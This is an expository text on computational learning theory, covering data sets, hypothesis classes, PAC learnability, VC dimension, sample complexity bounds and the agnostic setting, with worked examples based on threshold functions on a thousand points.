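# Concept classes, learnability and the checking of learned models

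## Data sets, models and the map between them

Computational learning theory is the mathematical study of programs that find a rule from examples. Its standard problem is classification, in which a program takes a list of labeled inputs and produces a function that also labels inputs outside the list. Spam filters and networks that recognize handwritten digits are made this way. The theory treats the program as a map from lists of examples to functions. Its theorems concern how many examples the program needs, how often the resulting function is wrong, and how much an outsider can find out about either.

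### Inputs, labels and lists

The raw material is a set $X$ of possible inputs and a set $Y$ of possible labels. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, imagine a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to predict which papayas taste good. An input is a papaya, which the newcomer describes by its colour and softness, and the label is 1 for tasty and 0 for not. An example is a pair $(x, y)$ of an input and its label. A data set is a finite list of examples,

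$$S = ((x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_m, y_m)),$$

and in spite of the name it really is a list: the same example can occur twice, and some procedures return a different function when the order changes.

The universe of data sets is the collection of all such lists, of every length, including the empty one. In symbols it is $\bigcup_{m \ge 0} (X \times Y)^m$. Anyone who trains a model holds just one member of this universe, but a learning procedure is a map on the whole of it, so it also fixes what the model would have been had the data come out differently. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, define a procedure in essentially this form:

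$$A : \bigcup_{m \ge 0} (X \times Y)^m \times [0,1] \to \{\text{functions from } X \text{ to } Y\}.$$

The extra argument $\xi$, a number between 0 and 1, is the random seed. Many procedures make random choices as they run. Luo and Barber mention stochastic gradient descent, the usual family of methods for training neural networks. A single real number has enough digits to supply all of those choices. A deterministic procedure does not use the seed. The data set and the seed together determine the output, a function $A(S; \xi)$ called the model. Learning theorists also call it a hypothesis, a predictor or a classifier.

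This definition does not require $A$ to perform well, so a procedure that returns the constant 0 for every data set qualifies. Heinz (2015), writing about how children and machines acquire language, describes the learners in all computational learning theories as functions from experience to languages, and says that most of the dispute is over what should count as learning.

### Thresholds on a thousand points

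Let the inputs be the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 and the labels 0 and 1. For each whole number $t$ from 1 to 1,001, the threshold function $h_t$ labels every input that is at least $t$ as 1 and the rest as 0. Thus $h_1$ labels every input 1, and $h_{1001}$ labels every input 0. There are 1,001 threshold functions, a tiny share of the $2^{1000}$ ways to label the inputs. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, use the mirror image of this example, rays on a line, as their first illustration and note that rays can split $r$ points in at most $r + 1$ ways.

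Now take a data set of six examples:

$$S = ((640, 1), (120, 0), (498, 1), (411, 0), (902, 1), (305, 0)).$$

A threshold is consistent with $S$ if it gives all six inputs their listed labels. It must be at least 412 because 411 is labeled 0, and at most 498 because 498 is labeled 1. The other four examples add no restriction. The consistent thresholds are therefore the 87 integers from 412 to 498. A procedure that always returns the smallest consistent threshold returns $h_{412}$.

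The rule is undefined on lists that no threshold fits. If the label of 640 were 0, for example, 498 would have the label 1 while the larger input 640 had the label 0, so there would be no smallest consistent threshold. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), avoid this problem by restricting the domain of their learning functions to lists that some function in the class could have labelled. To cover the whole universe, the natural extension of the rule is to return the smallest of the thresholds that mislabel the fewest examples. On the altered list, every threshold from 412 to 498 and from 641 to 902 mislabels one example, and all the others mislabel more, so the extended rule returns $h_{412}$ again. On the empty list, every threshold ties and the rule returns $h_1$.

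Empirical risk minimisation means picking a function from a class because it makes the fewest mistakes on the data. Livni (2021), in *The PAC Model*, remarks that it is more a meta-algorithm than an algorithm, and the example supports this. On the original list, 87 functions tie for the fewest mistakes, so the principle needs a tie-break ("take the smallest") to define a map from data sets to models.

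The map is also far from one-to-one. With 2,000 possible examples, there are $2000^6$, or about $6.4 \times 10^{19}$, lists of length six, but only 1,001 models. Even excluding lists with contradictory labels, about $6 \times 10^{15}$ lists of six lead to $h_{412}$. These are the lists that contain 411 with the label 0 and whose examples $h_{412}$ all labels correctly. Someone who has only the model cannot tell which of these lists produced it.

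### Concept class and hypothesis class

Statements about learning usually involve two sets of functions. The concept class contains the target, which is the function a procedure is meant to find. If the target may lie outside the concept class, the best function in the class becomes the standard for judging the model. The hypothesis class is the set of functions the procedure can return. Livni (2017), in *Brief Overview*, defines the two separately, but his 2021 lecture notes treat the terms as synonyms. Much of the literature also uses them interchangeably, so readers have to check which set a given theorem refers to.

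Learning is proper when the procedure returns only members of the concept class, and improper when it may return something else. The smallest-threshold rule is proper. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) also defines learning as proper, since the algorithm must output a program from the same class as the program that labelled the examples. Blumer and colleagues let the hypothesis class differ from the concept class because this sometimes makes the computation easier.

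Some improper procedures are useless. The memorising procedure, for example, stores the data set and returns a model that repeats the stored label for any input in it and answers 0 for everything else. On the six examples above, this model gives the label 1 only to 498, 640 and 902, so it is not a threshold function, yet it makes no mistakes on the data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set an exercise to show that, for any data set of points in space, there is a polynomial that is non-negative exactly where the memorising model answers 1. A procedure as ordinary as searching all polynomials for a good fit can therefore return the memorising model.

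The remedy in their textbook is to fix a restricted class before seeing any data. They call this restriction an inductive bias. However, a small class may contain nothing close to the truth.

### Two kinds of error, and the distribution behind them

The training error of a model $h$ is the share of the data set that it mislabels:

$$L_S(h) = \frac{|\{i : h(x_i) \neq y_i\}|}{m}.$$

Anyone who has the data set can compute it. The true error is the probability that $h$ mislabels a new example from the distribution $D$ that the data came from:

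$$L_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim D}[h(x) \neq y].$$

Nobody can compute the true error from the data set alone, because it depends on $D$.

Thresholds show how strongly it depends on $D$. Suppose the true labels come from $h_{450}$. The table compares three models that all fit the six examples perfectly. In the third column, all thousand inputs are equally likely. In the fourth, half of the probability is on input 430 and the other half is spread evenly over all thousand inputs.

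| Model | Training error | True error, even distribution | True error, half the weight on 430 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_{412}$, smallest consistent threshold | 0 | 0.038 | 0.519 |
| $h_{498}$, largest consistent threshold | 0 | 0.048 | 0.024 |
| Memorising model | 0 | 0.548 | 0.274 |

Under the even distribution, $h_{412}$ is the best of the three. With half the weight on 430, it is the worst, and it is wrong more often than a coin flip would be. A model's error is defined only relative to a distribution, which is the plainest reason for assuming one. The distribution has to be unknown because a person who already knew how inputs and labels arise would not need examples. Valiant allows the distribution to be arbitrary. Blumer and colleagues give the example of learning what counts as a "medium build" from men's heights and weights. Because height and weight are related in ways that nobody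 wants to model first, Blumer and colleagues ask for a rule whose accuracy holds under any joint distribution of the two.

To connect the data set to future inputs, we must also assume that the examples are independent draws from the same $D$ that later supplies the test cases ("i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). Without this assumption, somebody could hand over six examples that all lie above 900, and nothing would follow about the label of 430. Six independent draws from the lopsided distribution in the table would all miss the input 430 only about 1.6 per cent of the time, so a data set like $S$, which leaves $h_{412}$ with an error above one half, is rare but possible. Similarly, in the papaya story of *Understanding Machine Learning*, the newcomer may happen to taste only bad fruit on an island where 70 per cent of the fruit is good. The theorems of the field therefore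 include two tolerances, a permitted error $\epsilon$ and a permitted probability $\delta$ of drawing a misleading data set.

The same assumption explains why a training error of zero can mean so little. If a function is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its training error is an average over independent draws, and the expected value of that average is the true error. This need not hold for a model that a procedure chose using the same draws. The memorising model, for example, has zero training error on every list without contradictions, so its training error gives no information about how well it does on other data.

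The distribution also makes it possible to speak of the error of a procedure, which Luo and Barber are careful to separate from the error of a model. The model's error concerns the one function that came out. The procedure's error, for data sets of size $m$, is the average of the model's error over everything that could have come out:

$$R_{D,m}(A) = \mathbb{E}\,[L_D(A(S; \xi))],$$

where the average runs over random data sets of $m$ examples and random seeds. For the smallest-threshold rule with six examples, the even distribution and the target $h_{450}$, this comes to about 0.14. The model $h_{412}$ has an error of 0.038. The data set $S$ was a lucky one, because it happened to include an input fairly close below 450, and a researcher who reported 0.038 as the typical performance of the rule would be off by a factor of more than three.

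Errors also differ in direction. If the labels come from some threshold, the smallest consistent threshold can only be too low, so its only mistakes are answering 1 where the truth is 0. The largest consistent threshold can only be too high, so it never answers 1 wrongly. Valiant's definition likewise requires that the learned program never output 1 when it should not, but lets it miss a small fraction of the cases where it should. He notes that the classes in his paper allow this one-sided error and that other problems may require tolerating both kinds of mistake.

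### The realisable and the agnostic setting

All of these figures are based on the assumption that a threshold function labels the data. This is the realisable setting, in which some member of the concept class has true error zero. Livni gives several reasons to think this assumption is strong. People who label data by hand make mistakes, and some of the data may be untypical or corrupt. The user may also prefer a simple class that can be evaluated quickly, even knowing that it contains no perfect function.

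The agnostic setting drops the assumption that the labels come from a function in the concept class. The distribution is now over inputs and labels jointly, so the same input can be labelled 1 in one example and 0 in another. The goal changes from finding a model with small error to finding a near-optimal one, whose true error is at most $\epsilon$ above that of the best function in the concept class.

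Suppose, for instance, that noise flips each label of $h_{450}$ with probability 0.1 and that all inputs are equally likely. Then $h_{450}$ has a true error of 0.1, and no function can do better. The model $h_{412}$ disagrees with $h_{450}$ on 38 inputs, where it is wrong nine times in ten instead of one time in ten, so its true error is 0.1304. This is near-optimal for $\epsilon = 0.05$ but not for $\epsilon = 0.03$. A user who saw only the 0.1304 could not tell whether the procedure had done badly or the labels were noisy.

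### Where a neural network fits

A neural network fits this scheme if we distinguish the function it computes from the numbers that represent that function. The smallest case is a single unit with a weight $w$ and an offset $b$, which outputs 1 when $wx + b \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. With $w = 1$ and $b = -412$, the unit computes $h_{412}$. It computes the same function with $w = 2$ and $b = -824$, or with $w = 1$ and $b = -411.5$, since no whole number lies between 411.5 and 412. Infinitely many pairs $(w, b)$ therefore represent the same model. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) makes the same distinction for programs in general. In its terms, a learning algorithm outputs a representation, which generates a function when a machine executes it.

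The unit can also represent reversed thresholds, because a negative weight makes it give 1 to the small inputs. On the points 1 to 1,000, it can represent exactly 2,000 functions, because there are 1,001 thresholds and 1,001 reversed thresholds, and the two constant functions are in both lists. If the concept class contains only the thresholds, a procedure that trains this unit may well be improper.

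In larger networks too, the architecture, meaning the number of layers and units, the connections between them and the operation that each unit performs, determines which functions the weights can represent, and the class is the set of these functions. Different weights can again give the same function. For example, swapping two units in a layer together with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the function. The class is also finite on any real computer. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that there are infinitely many rectangles in the plane, but only finitely many whose coordinates fit into 64-bit numbers. Likewise, a network's weights have only finitely many possible settings, although the number is extremely large.

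A learning procedure requires more than an architecture. One must also choose the loss (the numerical penalty for wrong answers that training is meant to reduce), the optimiser, its step size, the number of examples it uses per step, the number of steps and the method for choosing the starting weights. In stochastic gradient descent, the seed then determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. At each step, the optimiser takes a few examples, computes how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights after the last step define the model. The optimiser, its settings and the seed together fix the map, and two maps with the same architecture can otherwise have little in common. On the six examples above, one seed might lead the single unit to the threshold 430 and another to 471, both with zero training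 error.

In practice, the optimiser may be able to reach only a small part of the set of functions that the architecture allows, so the hypothesis class, strictly defined, can be smaller than that set. If an engineer tries twenty step sizes and keeps the model that looks best, the map from data set to model also includes the search over step sizes and the choice of model.

### A short history

The theory grew out of separate lines of work. In Moscow, where learning machines were a popular research subject in the 1960s, Vapnik and Chervonenkis drafted their main results by July 1966, announced them in a three-page note in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. They worked out when the observed frequencies of all events in a class approach their true probabilities simultaneously. A procedure that compares many functions on one data set needs this guarantee. Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013) traces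 the true beginnings of statistical learning theory to the 1968 note, which already mentions constructing learning algorithms. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proposed a model without probabilities. In Papazov and Flammarion's restatement, the learner receives observations one at a time, in any order that eventually covers every input, and names a hypothesis after each. It succeeds if its hypothesis is correct from some point on, however late. Valiant's 1984 paper required only that the learner produce an approximately correct program with high probability, but limited it to a number of steps that grows only polynomially. Five years later, Blumer and colleagues combined his model with the Moscow results and proved that a class is learnable under every distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible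 way.

### Five things to check

Someone who receives the model $h_{412}$ may want to know several different things, and evidence about one can be useless for another.

- The class: whether any procedure at all could learn thresholds from examples, and from how many. This concerns the set of 1,001 functions and needs neither a data set nor a model.
- The model: how often $h_{412}$ itself is wrong on new inputs. Where it came from makes no difference here.
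- The procedure: how well the smallest-threshold rule does over all the data sets it might have received, and how stable it is. Without the example $(411, 0)$ the rule would have returned $h_{306}$; without any one of the other five it would still have returned $h_{412}$.
- The data's fit to the assumptions: whether the labels really follow a threshold, and whether the inputs really are independent draws from a distribution of the kind that the guarantee presupposes.
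- The model's origin: whether $h_{412}$ came from the data set and the procedure that its supplier names, and whether anyone altered it afterwards. A copy that answers 0 on the single input 777 and agrees with $h_{412}$ everywhere else differs from it in true error by only 0.001 under the even distribution, and a test on a hundred random inputs would miss the change about nine times out of ten.

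## When a concept class can be learned from examples

Valiant's model, later called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, defines precisely what it means for a class to be learnable from examples. For functions with two labels, whether a class is learnable can be determined from a single whole number.

### The definition and the order of its quantifiers

A concept class $C$ is PAC learnable if there exist a learning procedure $A$ and a function $m(\epsilon, \delta)$ such that, for all $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, for every distribution $D$ over the inputs and for every target $c$ in $C$, a data set $S$ of at least $m(\epsilon, \delta)$ independent draws from $D$, with labels from $c$, satisfies

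$$\Pr_S[L_D(A(S)) \le \epsilon] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) defines the sample complexity of the class as the smallest number of examples with which some procedure achieves this for the given $\epsilon$ and $\delta$.

The definition fixes the procedure before the target, so one procedure must work for every target in the class. If the order were reversed, each target could have its own procedure that ignores the data and returns that target, and every class would be learnable from zero examples.

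The number of examples also cannot depend on the distribution or the target, so a user can work out how much data to collect knowing only the class. More classes become learnable if the number may depend on the target. Blumer and colleagues give the example of finite unions of intervals on the line. No fixed number of examples is enough for all of them, but a practical algorithm learns a union of $s$ intervals from a number that grows with $s$. However, a user who does not know $s$ cannot tell when the data set is large enough.

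Because the guarantee covers every distribution, the user does not have to model the inputs, but the learner has to meet the guarantee even in the worst case. The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for inputs so rare that the data set probably lacks them, and $\delta$ allows for a data set that is unrepresentative as a whole.

Textbooks differ on how fast $m(\epsilon, \delta)$ may grow. Blum and Sharma (2025), in *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design*, require it to be polynomial, while Blumer and colleagues allow any function. The two requirements are equivalent when there are two labels, because any learnable class can then be learned from a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than $1/\epsilon$.

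The agnostic version asks for a near-optimal model instead, whatever the joint distribution of inputs and labels.

### Finite classes

Every finite class is learnable in the realisable setting, and the proof is short. Let $H$ be the class, and let the procedure return any member of $H$ that is consistent with the data. Call a function bad if its true error exceeds $\epsilon$. A bad function labels one random example correctly with probability below $1 - \epsilon$, so it labels all $m$ examples correctly with probability below $(1-\epsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\epsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad functions. The probability that at least one of them fits the data is therefore at most $|H|e^{-\epsilon m}$, and this is no more than $\delta$ once

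$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

With that many examples, the probability is at least $1-\delta$ that every consistent function is good, so the procedure can pick any of them.

For the 1,001 thresholds with $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the formula gives $(6.91 + 3.00)/0.05$, or 199 examples after rounding up.

The number of examples actually needed is lower, and for thresholds we can find it exactly. The smallest-threshold rule has an error above 0.05 only if no example falls in the stretch of inputs just below the target that carries a little more than 0.05 of the probability. With 59 examples this happens with probability at most $0.95^{59} = 0.0485$, so 59 are enough. An argument from Blumer and colleagues shows that 58 are too few for any deterministic procedure. Suppose two thresholds agree on an input $a$ and disagree on an input $b$, where $b$ has probability just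 over 0.05 and $a$ has the rest. All 58 examples are copies of $a$ with probability about 0.051. The procedure then gives $b$ the same label whichever threshold is the target, so it is wrong for one of them. The general formula gives more than three times the necessary number because it adds up 1,001 probabilities as if the functions failed separately, although neighbouring thresholds mostly fail together.

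The same formula applies to a neural network with one million parameters of 16 bits each, which can represent at most $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ functions. The natural logarithm of that number is about 11.1 million, so the bound is about 222 million examples, or 222 per parameter. The bound holds for every distribution and every training method, and it grows only in proportion to the memory the parameters take up. But it assumes that some setting of the parameters labels all inputs correctly and that training finds a setting that makes no mistakes on the training data.

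The bound shows that 222 million examples are sufficient, but the network may need fewer. The bound depends on the number of bits used to store the network, so adding a thousand parameters that have no effect on the output would raise it. For a network trained on 50,000 examples, solving the formula for $\epsilon$ gives an error of at most 222, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. Sharper bounds for networks have to use more than the size of the class.

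### Shattering and the VC dimension

The formula gives no finite bound when $H$ is infinite, yet some infinite classes are easy to learn. One such class is the axis-parallel rectangles in the plane, which Blumer and colleagues consider first. Their procedure returns the smallest rectangle around the examples labelled 1. To bound its error, they mark off a strip with probability $\epsilon/4$ along each side of the target rectangle, on the inside. If every strip contains an example, the part of the target outside the returned rectangle has probability at most $\epsilon$. This happens with probability at least $1 - \delta$ once $m \ge (4/\epsilon)\ln(4/\delta)$. For $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$, 351 examples are enough.

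Learnability depends on how many ways the class can label a finite set of inputs. A class shatters a set of inputs if its functions produce every possible assignment of 0s and 1s to that set. The VC dimension is the size of the largest shattered set, or infinite if there is no largest one.

Thresholds have VC dimension 1. They can give a single input either label, but they can never label the smaller of two inputs 1 and the larger 0. Intervals, which label the inputs between two endpoints 1, have VC dimension 2. They can produce all four labellings of two inputs, but no interval contains the outer two of three inputs without the middle one.

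The VC dimension of lines in the plane, with either side labelled 1, is 3. A line can separate any subset of a triangle's corners from the rest, but no set of four points allows this. If one of the four points lies in the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from all three. Otherwise the four points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, and no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, because the diagonals cross.

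The VC dimension of a finite class is at most $\log_2|H|$, since shattering $d$ points takes $2^d$ functions. It can be far smaller. For linear separators on $n$ yes-or-no inputs, which Blumer and colleagues consider, the logarithm of the number of functions grows as $n^2$, while the VC dimension is at most $n + 1$. The number of parameters does not bound the VC dimension. The class of functions that output 1 when $\sin(\theta x)$ is positive has a single parameter, $\theta$, but its VC dimension is infinite.

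A finite VC dimension also limits the labellings of larger sets. Sauer's lemma, which several mathematicians found independently around 1970, states that a class of VC dimension $d$ can label $m$ inputs in at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{m}{i} \le \left(\frac{em}{d}\right)^d$$

ways, where the second expression is valid for $m \ge d \ge 1$. The count grows as a power of $m$, not exponentially.

| Class | VC dimension | Most labellings of 100 inputs | Limit from Sauer's lemma |
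|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on the line | 1 | 101 | 101 |
| Intervals on the line | 2 | 5,051 | 5,051 |
| Lines in the plane | 3 | 9,902 | 166,751 |
| All functions on the line | infinite | about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | none |

### Why training error can serve as a check

For a function $h$ that someone fixes before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent draws, gives

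$$\Pr[|L_S(h) - L_D(h)| > \epsilon] \le 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}.$$

By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 independent random examples are enough to estimate the error of a hypothesis fixed in advance to within $\epsilon = 0.05$, with probability at least $1 - \delta = 0.95$. This guarantee doesn't cover a trained model tested on its own training examples, because the training procedure chose the model for doing well on them.

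Uniform convergence closes this gap. A class has the uniform convergence property if, for every $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, there is a number of examples from which on, for every distribution and with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\sup_{h \in H} |L_S(h) - L_D(h)| \le \epsilon.$$

Because the supremum is inside the probability, the same data set has to be representative for all functions in the class at once. The inequality therefore holds for whichever function the procedure then picks, regardless of how it picks. For the 1,001 thresholds, summing Hoeffding's bound over the class shows that 2,120 examples are enough, less than three times the number for a single function.

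Suppose an engineer has 2,120 independent examples and chooses a threshold by any method, even by looking at a plot of the data, and that its training error is 0.12. Without further data, the engineer can conclude that the threshold's true error lies between 0.07 and 0.17, unless the data set is one of the misleading ones, which occur at most 5 per cent of the time. The memorising procedure has no such guarantee, because its class of models is so rich that it always contains one with zero training error.

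For binary classification, uniform convergence, learnability and finite VC dimension are equivalent. In *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, Krapp and Wirth (2024) prove this for the agnostic setting by showing that four statements are equivalent: the class has finite VC dimension; it has the uniform convergence property; every procedure that comes close enough to minimising training error within the class learns it; and at least one procedure learns it.

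The proof that finite VC dimension gives uniform convergence uses an imaginary second data set of the same size. If some function's training error is far from its true error, its training error is probably also far from its error on the second data set. Comparing the two data sets involves only their $2m$ inputs, which the class can label in at most $(2em/d)^d$ ways by Sauer's lemma. The union bound can therefore sum over labellings instead of functions. The logarithm of the number of labellings grows only as $d \ln m$, while the exponent in Hoeffding's bound grows in proportion to $m$, so the sum goes to zero as $m$ grows.

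From uniform convergence to learning takes one line. If all training errors are within $\epsilon$ of the true errors, $\hat h$ has the lowest training error, and $h^*$ has the lowest true error, then

$$L_D(\hat h) \le L_S(\hat h) + \epsilon \le L_S(h^*) + \epsilon \le L_D(h^*) + 2\epsilon.$$

The theorem needs a technical condition because its proof uses the probability that some function in the class has a misleading training error, and for an uncountable class this event may not have a probability. Krapp and Wirth therefore require two quantities to be measurable: the largest gap in the class between training error and true error, and the largest gap between the errors on two data sets. The problem cannot arise for countable classes, which include everything that a computer can store. Krapp and Wirth also show that the theorem covers networks with real-valued weights and the common activation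 functions (ReLU and the sigmoid), so a fixed architecture of this kind has finite VC dimension. Outside binary classification, the learnability of some problems can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms of mathematics.

### No free lunch

The remaining step, from learnability back to finite VC dimension, is the content of the no-free-lunch theorem. Take $d$ inputs that the class shatters and let all of them be equally likely. The procedure receives $m$ examples, so at least $d - m$ of the inputs do not occur in its data set. Consider one of those. Among the labellings of the $d$ inputs that agree with the data, exactly half give it the label 1. Whatever the model answers there, it is wrong for half of the possible targets. The average error over all targets is therefore at least

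$$\frac{d - m}{2d},$$

and some target in the class has at least this average error.

With $m = d/2$, the expression equals one quarter. Since the error cannot exceed 1, an average of one quarter means that the error is at least one eighth with probability at least one seventh. If the VC dimension is infinite, there are $2m$ shattered inputs for every $m$, so no number of examples reliably brings the error below one eighth. The argument applies to any learning procedure, including improper ones and those with unlimited running time.

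A class with a large but finite VC dimension is learnable only in a weak sense. For example, the class of all $2^{1000}$ functions on the inputs 1 to 1,000 has VC dimension 1,000. If all inputs are equally likely, about 61 per cent of them have not occurred after 500 examples, and the error, averaged over targets, is about 0.30 for any procedure that keeps the labels it has been given. Bringing this average down to 0.05 takes 2,302 examples, more than two per input, by which point about 90 per cent of the inputs have occurred.

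The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all targets and all distributions without restricting the class. It does not prove that no learning method is better than any other, though it is sometimes quoted as proof of this. The average gives equal weight to every labelling, and most labellings have no pattern, whereas the tasks that people set for learning programs may be a very unusual selection.

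### How many examples the best procedure needs

Let $d$ be the VC dimension. In the realisable setting, as Hanneke sums up the earlier work, every procedure needs at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{d-1}{32\epsilon},\ \frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right\}$$

examples when $\epsilon \le 1/8$ and $\delta \le 1/100$. The second term comes from the two-input argument above. The first refines the no-free-lunch argument by putting most of the probability on one uninformative input and spreading a weight proportional to $\epsilon$ over $d - 1$ others, so that most examples teach the procedure nothing.

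In the other direction, Blumer and colleagues proved that any procedure that returns a consistent member of the class succeeds with

$$\max\left\{\frac{4}{\epsilon}\log_2\frac{2}{\delta},\ \frac{8d}{\epsilon}\log_2\frac{13}{\epsilon}\right\}$$

examples. For $d = 1$ and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$ this is 1,284, compared with the 59 that thresholds really need. The larger number covers every class of VC dimension 1 and every consistent way of choosing.

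Apart from constants, the two bounds differ by a factor of $\log(1/\epsilon)$, and some consistent procedures do need the extra examples. Suppose there are 20 equally likely inputs, and the class consists of the function that is 0 everywhere and the 20 functions that are 1 on a single input. The target is the all-zero function. One consistent procedure returns a function that is 1 on an input missing from the data, whenever there is such an input. Its error stays at 0.05 until every input has occurred, and it takes 117 examples for that to happen with 95 per cent probability. With $N$ inputs, the number of examples grows as $N \ln N$. A procedure that returns the all-zero function whenever it fits the data has zero error on this target with any number of examples.

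Hanneke removed the factor for every class in 2015, building on an idea of Hans Simon. His procedure trains many consistent functions on overlapping parts of the data and lets them vote. It sets aside part of the data, divides the rest into three blocks, and calls itself three times on the part set aside, each time adding two of the three blocks to the training data. The votes from one call thus never depend on the block left out of it, while all functions from the other two calls fit that block. If the first group is wrong on a region with substantial probability, the block contains many examples from that region, and the other two groups label those correctly. Joint mistakes are therefore rare, and a majority vote goes wrong only where many voters are wrong together. The resulting sample complexity is of the order of

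$$\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon},$$

which matches the lower bound up to a constant. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) points out that this procedure is improper, since a majority vote of functions in the class need not belong to the class.

Later work simplified the procedure. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, showed that bagging, a 1996 method that trains each voter on a random resample of the data, is also optimal and needs only a logarithmic number of resamples. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, reduced the vote to three functions, each trained on a different third of the data. They proved that the vote's average error is optimal, which no single consistent function can achieve in general, and conjectured that its high-probability guarantee is optimal too. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved the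 conjecture. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three functions are wrong. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* shows that the overlap between the error regions of two independently trained functions has probability of order $d/n$ for $n$ examples, even when each region alone is larger.

"Optimal" here refers to the rate of growth. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's bound has a constant of $10^7$, so for thresholds with $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$ it guarantees success only with at least about 800 million examples. The older bound of 1,284 examples is more useful in practice. The large constant probably has more to do with the proof than with the procedure itself.

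### The price of dropping realisability

In the agnostic setting, the number of examples needed grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, for the same reason that telling a coin that lands heads with probability $0.5 + \epsilon$ from one with probability $0.5 - \epsilon$ takes a number of tosses proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. For the 1,001 thresholds, the one-line argument above guarantees a model with error within 0.05 of the best if all training errors are within 0.025 of the true errors. This takes 8,479 examples, compared with 199 under the realisable bound.

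Minimising training error achieves the optimal order, $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$, if we consider only the worst case over all distributions. The comparison changes when the lowest error in the class, $L^*$, enters the formula. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, proved that minimising training error, like every other proper procedure, then falls short of the optimum by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln(1/L^*)}$ in the error. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed an improper procedure whose true error, with $n$ examples, exceeds $L^*$ by at most a constant times

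$$\sqrt{\frac{L^*(d + \ln(1/\delta))}{n}} + \frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

This matches the known lower bound for every value of $L^*$, again with a very large constant ($7 \times 10^8$).

The formula implies that the number of examples needed is proportional to $L^*/\epsilon^2 + 1/\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, this sum is 100 if the class contains a perfect function and only 200 if its best function is wrong 1 per cent of the time, but 1,100 if its best function is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

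A class may fail to fit the labels because they are partly random or because they follow a fixed rule outside the class. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies the second case by itself. Its motivating example is a medical scan detailed enough to determine whether an abnormality is present, by a rule too complicated for the class. The number of examples needed depends on the diameter $K$ of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its functions disagree. If $K$ is infinite, the number still grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, even though no label is random. If $K$ is finite, it drops to the order of $K^{1/3}/\epsilon$, leaving out logarithms and the dependence on $d$ and $\delta$. The procedure behind this bound combines minimising training error with memorising labels, which is useful because an input's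 label never changes. The thresholds on 1 to 1,000 have diameter 1,000, so $K^{1/3}$ is 10. Thresholds on the whole line have infinite diameter, so a fixed labelling rule brings no comparable reduction in the number of examples.

### Enough examples, but not enough time

The discussion so far has left out running time. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) describes Hanneke's learner as a vote among functions, each found by minimising training error on part of the data. The learner is therefore infeasible if even one round of this training is infeasible. Its recursion triples the number of functions each time the data set grows fourfold, so a million examples lead to roughly 59,000 rounds.

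Three-term DNF formulas are the standard example of a class where few examples are enough but finding a formula that fits them is hard. Such a formula joins three terms by "or", and each term joins some of the $n$ yes-or-no inputs, or their negations, by "and". In each term an input occurs plain, negated or not at all, so there are at most $3^{3n}$ formulas. For $n = 100$ and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$, 6,652 examples are enough by the finite-class bound. However, finding a three-term formula that fits a given list of examples is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A fast proper learner would give such a method if we let $D$ be uniform on the $m$ examples in the list and set $\epsilon$ below $1/m$, because an error of at most $\epsilon$ would then mean no mistakes on the list.

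An improper learner avoids the difficulty. By the distributive law, every three-term DNF formula equals a conjunction of clauses, each of which joins at most three inputs or negated inputs by "or". The learner starts with all such clauses and, for each example labelled 1, deletes those that the example makes false. The clauses of the target always remain, so the result fits all the data, and the computation takes polynomial time. For $n = 100$ there are about 1.3 million clauses. The larger hypothesis class raises the finite-class bound from 6,652 examples to about 18 million, so the learner runs faster but, judging by this bound, needs more examples.

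Blumer and colleagues ended their 1989 paper by asking whether tradeoffs between the number of examples and the amount of computation occur in general. Work from 2000 onwards found classes that have such tradeoffs, under cryptographic assumptions. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) replaced the cryptographic assumptions with standard assumptions about NP-hard problems, and its lower bounds also hold for improper learners.

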